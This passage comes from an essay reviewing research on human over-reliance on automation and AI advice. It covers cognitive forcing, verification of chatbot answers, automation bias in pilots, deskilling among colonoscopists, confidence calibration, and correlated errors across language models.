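Fok and Weld also question the usual way of counting over-reliance. In the example at the start of this section, someone who sensibly stops checking at a 5 per cent error rate accepts 5 wrong answers in 100, and most studies would count all five as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the machine to do better than the person would alone. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a machine 99.999 per cent, following the machine is the right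 policy even in the rare case where it is wrong. This is a fairer way to judge the person, but anyone responsible for the results still needs to know how many errors the person accepted.

### Attempts to make people check

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

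When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, still below the 49 per cent for people with no AI on the same questions.

Across all questions, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing, 56 per cent with AI but no forcing, and 42 per cent with no AI. They also considered the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped with the AI's errors only among people who enjoy mental effort.

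Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it less convenient to rely on the AI. A 30-second wait reduces the time a person would save by not thinking, though it doesn't make checking any easier.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three gentler measures. In the experiment, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. A quarter of them saw the advice as it was. For another quarter, it ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Others saw highlighting on words the model had been uncertain about, or an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion. On the logic questions, where half the advice was wrong, the results were:

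| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Rate of following right advice ÷ rate of following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three measures made people reject wrong advice more often. With highlighting and the implicit answer, people also seemed to follow right advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio in the last column, but not for the jars. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because it is one result with a p-value of 0.04 among about a dozen comparisons. The experimenters had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read the reminder to verify could do little except think again.

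On the jars, people spent nearly twice as long on the implicit answer, relative to their first attempt, as on ordinary advice. They followed 67 per cent of good advice when it was implicit, compared with 91 per cent when it was ordinary, counting any movement toward the advice as following it. Some people probably decided that the sum wasn't worth doing. On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had decided correctly, so they could not use their confidence to tell when to check again.

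Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which a general warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail have looked more promising. In one study, they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. As in the experiments by Dzindolet's group, people benefited from knowing when to expect errors, because checking is most likely to be worthwhile then.

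### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Laboratory studies often prevent people from looking anything up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any source they liked while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Each person answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search.

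Most people either always checked or never did. 82 people opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. The other 54 checked only some answers, although 115 said afterwards that they checked only under certain conditions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other websites. People were as likely to check the chatbot's right answers as its wrong ones.

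This looks like habit, but the rule would produce the same behavior if all the answers seemed equally doubtful, because then either every answer or none would be worth checking. However, people were more likely to open a website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Their estimates of the chatbot's ability were not very accurate, and they often rejected right answers to questions they thought were too hard for it.

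People who checked were not noticeably more accurate, nor were those who visited more websites, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. Someone who looked up the plant question on Wikipedia could find a list that ranks Venezuela above Colombia, which would confirm the chatbot's wrong answer. In terms of the rule, these checks had a low chance of catching an error. People who knew more about AI were no more likely to check, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

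Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other AI tools as a way to check an answer. People who consulted these tools more were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. People who seek a second AI's opinion may simply be better at such questions.

Few studies record whether people check, so few could show any of this. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it or not. All 18 studies in their main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a study records only reliance, researchers can't distinguish someone who never checked from someone who checked and found a misleading page. Evidence from ordinary chatbot use is even rarer. Even Yazan and colleagues could study only people who agreed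 to have their browsing tracked, and most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

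## Why people miss errors they could have caught

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without looking it up may have decided that the search wasn't worth the trouble. In a cockpit or control room, the evidence against a wrong answer is often already on the panel, but people still miss it. For example, if a ship's radar aid doesn't flag a fast contact heading for the ship, an operator who is busy on the radio may not notice it on the screen. Researchers call this failure to act without an alert an omission error. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence within reach. An operator might report an airliner as a threat because the aid labelled it one, even though the screen shows it climbing along a scheduled route.

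Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both errors in airline pilots in 1998 and traced them to automation bias, which means using a machine's output in place of seeking and weighing information oneself. A related idea, complacency, means monitoring a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant.

### A hundred events on a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to watch their instruments with people who had only the instruments. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. If a gauge went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the matching button.

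Half the students also had an aid that gave instructions on what to press and when. They knew that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average without it |
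|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

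Across all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it, because those without it missed so many ordinary events. But a student who simply did whatever the aid said would have scored 88, and the aided students' own monitoring added less than one event to that score. The 1999 paper's claim that people did better without the aid is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

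These students underrated the aid. On average they believed that it caught about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. A researcher who measured only their opinions would have called them slightly distrustful. The students who made the most errors of both kinds tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

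The 3 per cent figure makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing a silent event, while only the right button counted on ordinary events. Both groups were scored this way, so the scoring can't explain the gap between them.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test with pilots. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire.

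Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though they knew the right procedure. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

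It is hard to tell from pilots' own accounts whether they misread the other indicators or never looked at them. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs they had expected but that had never appeared. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might therefore sincerely report having seen a second sign of fire.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. It may just mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. An airline therefore can't assume that telling its crews they are accountable will have the same effect.

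### Attention shared with other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how monitoring changes over time. Forty people flew a desktop simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

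After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks to do and no recent reason to worry about the automation.

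*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that attention is central to both complacency in watching a machine and automation bias in making decisions with its help. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and the person turns to the manual tasks, which nobody else is doing. The person then isn't looking when the machine misses something. With automation bias, a person given wrong advice skips the other evidence or looks at it without taking it in.

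Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Skitka tested three other remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. The first was a co-pilot, who also had multiplication problems to solve. Some students flew with one and the rest flew alone. The second was training before the flight. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, another was told that they must, and a third was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The last remedy was the word "Verify", which half of all crews saw beside every instruction.

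None of this had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6, but teaching people about both kinds of error did reduce commission errors. The difference makes sense, because a person can check an instruction with one glance at the gauge the aid has just named. To catch a problem the aid doesn't report, they have to keep watching everything throughout the flight, and a warning beforehand does little to make that easier.

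### What a perfect monitor would miss

In 2000, Neville Moray, whose group ran the simulated dairy, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers were using the word "complacency". A person with several displays can't watch all of them at once. Even a perfect monitor would look at each display only as often as its failure rate and the stakes justified, so it would seldom look at one where almost nothing happens and would miss some rare failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than a perfect monitor would have.

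In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made checking the gauges much less useful. The eight flights lasted about 4,000 seconds, and a gauge stayed in the red for 10 seconds, so a student had to look about 400 times to be sure of catching every event. Without the aid, those looks would have caught nearly 80 events, or one for every five looks. The aid announced all but 4 of the gauge events, so a student who had it would have caught only one unannounced event for every 100 looks. Students also had to handle a joystick, so those with the aid would be right to look less often. How much less depends on how much attention each look takes from their other work, which the experiment didn't measure.

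The 1993 experiment doesn't meet Moray and Inagaki's standard because it measured how many failures people noticed, not how often they looked. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* tried to address this by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and comparing it with data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this strategy, which is consistent with complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient, according to the paper.

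Skitka's omission errors come closer to meeting the standard, though the evidence is indirect. If the students with the aid had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the symbol on the circle better than the students without it, but there was no significant difference. They apparently looked at the gauges less without measurably improving their tracking, though this is only an inference without a record of their eye movements.

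The evidence on commission errors is much harder to dismiss. The aid identified which gauge to look at and when, only one instruction in 16 was wrong, and a glance would have revealed the error. The pilots also failed to meet a standard they had set out themselves. These experiments therefore give good evidence that people follow wrong prompts even when they can see contradictory information, and weaker evidence that people monitor machines too little when the machines give no prompt.

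Alberdi (2009) similarly criticizes the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user, to be fixed with more training, when several mechanisms can cause the same missed alarm. For example, a lack of alerts from the aid might change where a doctor looks on a scan without changing the doctor's opinion of the aid.

### Losing the skill that checking needs

Much checking takes skill that people can lose. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge warned that automation takes away the practice operators need for unusual situations. One irony is that designers automate a process because a machine can run it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience.

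Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

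Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Skill loss is only one possible reason for such a large drop in three months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill so quickly,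 and thinks they may have changed their habits.

Even on days with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived, though the drop was not significant. An aid that usually raises detection should have increased the rate. Either the doctors were searching less well even with its help, or something unrelated to AI lowered the rates both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the change in workload and call for randomised trials.

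*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
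|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This result is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned the comparison in advance, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

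Both results could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the Polish doctors had got used to the marks on the screen, they may have searched less actively on days when none appeared. That would be the kind of attention lapse Parasuraman and Manzey describe, and it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

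### When doctors get wrong advice from AI

In colonoscopy, the main worry is that doctors will overlook something. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) used mammograms to test commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

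Experience helped a great deal, but even radiologists who could read these scans well chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to judge even without the wrong advice, so that advice may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. And because the researchers deliberately inserted the errors, we can't tell from the experiment how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

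Advice from a language model is harder to check than a category on a scale, since it often comes with an argument that the doctor has to compare with the whole case. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on doctors who use AI and describes a trial in which a language model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. This resembles Skitka's finding that warnings help only up to a point, though the trial involved making a diagnosis rather than pressing a button.

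Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians evidently did not accept all of the model's answers, and they would have scored higher if they had. Sánchez thinks the evidence that relying on AI harms doctors' performance is too weak to show how large or lasting the harm is, because it comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits.

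### Can a more reliable machine be more dangerous?

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that improving a machine can make it more dangerous. People stay alert when a machine fails often, but they grow complacent as failures become rare, so they miss the ones that remain. Zerilli and his colleagues concluded that, with some exceptions, organisations should keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people.

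Whether this happens depends on two numbers:

Errors that get through = errors the machine makes × share of them that people miss

A more reliable machine lets more errors through only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the machine's errors shrink. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed to flag 6 events, and students missed an average of 2.44 of them. If an improved aid failed to flag only 3, students would miss more events than before only if their miss rate rose from 41 per cent to more than 81. If it failed to flag only 2, they would miss fewer than before even if they never looked at the gauges.

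The paradox can therefore occur only if the improvement is not too large. The same is true when people stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort. Whether an aid helps also depends on what it replaces. Skitka's students missed far more of the events the aid failed to flag than students working without it did, but they made fewer mistakes in total.

The 1993 experiment complicates Zerilli's explanation. The people who stopped noticing failures used automation whose reliability did not vary, and for some of them it was low throughout. Consistency seems to have mattered, not only high reliability. If so, people could also stop noticing the failures of a mediocre but consistent machine, and engineers could not keep operators alert just by leaving a machine imperfect.

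The largest test in medicine found no sign of the paradox. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer, either with AI support or by the standard method of two readings. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings matter most for Zerilli's argument, since they include the ones that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists became less watchful, the AI's help at least made up for it.

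Zerilli's claim is more plausible when errors differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an aid makes 10 errors a year, each of which does 1 unit of harm if missed, and people catch half of them, so the yearly harm is 5 units. An improved version makes only one error a year, but in a situation the operators have never had to handle by hand. They miss it, and it does 20 units of harm. The screening trials can't rule out this kind of danger, because they measure how people perform on common cases while the machine is working normally.

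## What people go by when they cannot check

The students and pilots who followed wrong instructions could have found the errors by looking at a gauge. Often people have no such way to check. For example, an officer who asks an aid whether a pilot meant a turn as a threat cannot look up what the pilot intended. People in this position rely on signs such as how sure the machine sounds, what reasons it gives, whether a second machine agrees and how well it has done before.

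A sign is useful if it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

Odds that an answer with the sign is right = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the sign ÷ share of wrong answers with the sign)

The radar aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. Suppose a sign appears with 80 per cent of the aid's right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. An answer with the sign then has odds of 36 to 1, or a 97 per cent chance of being right. If the sign appears with 80 per cent of both right and wrong answers, the odds stay at 9 to 1, even if people find the sign reassuring.

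### Stated confidence

Some aids display a number with each answer, such as "friend, 95 per cent". Like the probability in a forecast, the number is calibrated if it matches how often such answers turn out to be right. Suppose engineers check 100 answers:

| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
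| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more answers:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 6 percentage points. An operator who knew the table could correct for the error by reading "95" as 90 and "80" as 70.

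An aid that displayed 76 per cent beside every answer would have no calibration error, since 76 of the 100 answers are right, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also calculate the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the aid that always displays 76 per cent, 0.68 for the aid in the table, and 1 for an aid that gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

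A language model also has a confidence of this kind, in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but users normally see only its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that confidence readers pick up from the text. People read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

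People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers wanted the full range of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone used to a chatbot's performance on ordinary questions would expect better. But that doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

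In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, although the extra length did not help them pick out the right answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated how sure the model was but gave no reasons.

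The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases people's estimates were better on both measures, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they gave a different answer from the model they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5, are old, and newer ones may express their confidence differently.

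### Explanations and sources

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments. In the law-school experiment, an AI and its users did better together than either did alone. In the other two, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. With the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw which words had influenced the AI reached 88 per cent, so the explanation did not measurably improve accuracy.

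The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews themselves, and they found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the AI's arguments.

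Bansal and colleagues also tested an AI that gave arguments for its two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features on 308 people. With help from a fictional model called Theta, each person answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

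| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Three sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Only answers with sources got more agreement when Theta was right than when it was wrong.

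Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them, so checking helped somewhat. For everyone else, the links were only a sign that an answer might be right, and a worthless one, because the researchers had attached them to right and wrong answers equally often. Several participants still wrote that links made an answer more credible. On questions that Theta got wrong, average confidence was 5.4 out of 7 with sources and 4.9 without, so the links may well have made people who went along with wrong answers more confident.

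Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. None of the explanations for right answers had this fault, so a contradiction here always meant the answer was wrong. People still agreed with the answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose on only three questions, so some of that difference may be due to the questions themselves.

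People open sources more readily when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open each of the two documents behind a verdict with one click, in the same window. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

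Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Also seeing a written explanation made no clear difference, though people without one opened more of the documents. Participants did much better than Theta's users, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Everyone in the fact-checking study had the documents, so there is no comparison group without them. Participants could also easily decline a verdict by clicking a button marked "Do more research".

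The AI also gave a certainty percentage with its verdicts. Warren and colleagues had balanced the eight claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. People still used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the others. They could have discovered that the percentage was unrelated to accuracy only by checking the verdicts against the documents. The documents did not name their publishers, and some participants judged them by whether they contained statistics.

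Even a reader who opens every source sees only what the machine found. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six food-science researchers a tool for tracing a chatbot's answer back through a database to sentences in scientific papers. The researchers could spot when the chatbot had misread evidence and, thanks to their training, when some facts were missing from the database. But they had no way to notice that the retrieved evidence lacked a fact they didn't already know. This limits Fok and Weld's proposal that explanations should let people verify an answer, because a true and relevant quotation can support a conclusion that some other paper refutes.

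### When the machine asks questions or declines to answer

Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they give advice. The answers can improve the advice, but people also seem to read it less carefully after being asked. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as getting a smart lock installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they would rather fit the lock themselves. This group spent less time on the chatbot's response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it did not meet one of the requirements.

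The participants felt better understood, but their general trust in the chatbot was no higher. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the task that the chatbot had asked about. For example, a response might respect someone's wish for a professional installer but book one too late.

A machine can also be designed to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which makes the answers it does give more reliable. If the radar aid labelled contacts only in clear conditions, its labels would be right 97.5 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the operator would no longer need to know that clutter makes it unreliable. This works only if the designers know where the aid tends to fail.

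Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how withholding an AI's advice on some decisions affects how people respond to the advice it does give. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing an AI's recommendation. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions. The instructions had told them that it would give advice when its input was likely to be beneficial. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

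| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| The other 340 | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. The researchers chose at random when the AI would decline to give advice, and all the advice it gave was sound, so the times it declined were no evidence about the quality of its later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-described experts find it tiring to keep weighing a machine's opinion against their own, and are more receptive after a break.

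Another reason may be the advice the comparison group received. On two decisions where the AI might otherwise have stayed silent, it told these participants to take a particular good option even if they had already chosen another that was just as good. Confident people may have found this irritating and stopped listening. The AI could also give such advice on the last two decisions, so some of those who switched gained nothing.

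### Agreement between machines

When nobody can check a machine's answers, an obvious step is to consult a second machine. Suppose the ship has two radar aids, each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right about 81 contacts in 100 and both wrong about 1, and they will disagree about 18. When they agree, their label is right 81 times in 82, or 98.8 per cent of the time. But if the second aid is a copy of the first, they will always agree, and their label will be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as with one aid.

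Most pairs of machines fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. For two aids that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

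| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, per 100 contacts | Disagree, per 100 contacts | Shared labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 98.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 95.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 93.1% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 90.0% |

Two machines that share no code can still have correlated errors if the same cases are hard for both. Suppose different companies built the two radar aids, but both aids are wrong 2.5 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 40 per cent of the time in clutter. Even if their errors are independent in any given weather, both will be wrong on about 3.25 contacts in 100, a correlation of 0.25. When they agree on a label in clutter, it is right only 69 per cent of the time. An operator who treats agreement as near-proof will make mistakes mostly in bad weather, when a second opinion seems most valuable.

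Language models share a lot of training text, and they often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. If the models had chosen at random, about 8 would be expected to pick the most popular answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between the two models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

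A common suggestion is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9 per cent of the false statements in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs. Mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs when the verdicts were read with a second method.

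The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two aids that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the cases in which both are wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 per 100. Cutting both error rates to 7 per cent and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.8. Adding more models also has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

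They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking every question in two opposite forms. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must have made an error together. In their example, both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. A person who knew no arithmetic could find those 6. In the other 4 pairs, the models reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. A model trained to be consistent will produce few contradictions to find, whatever its accuracy.

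### Track records

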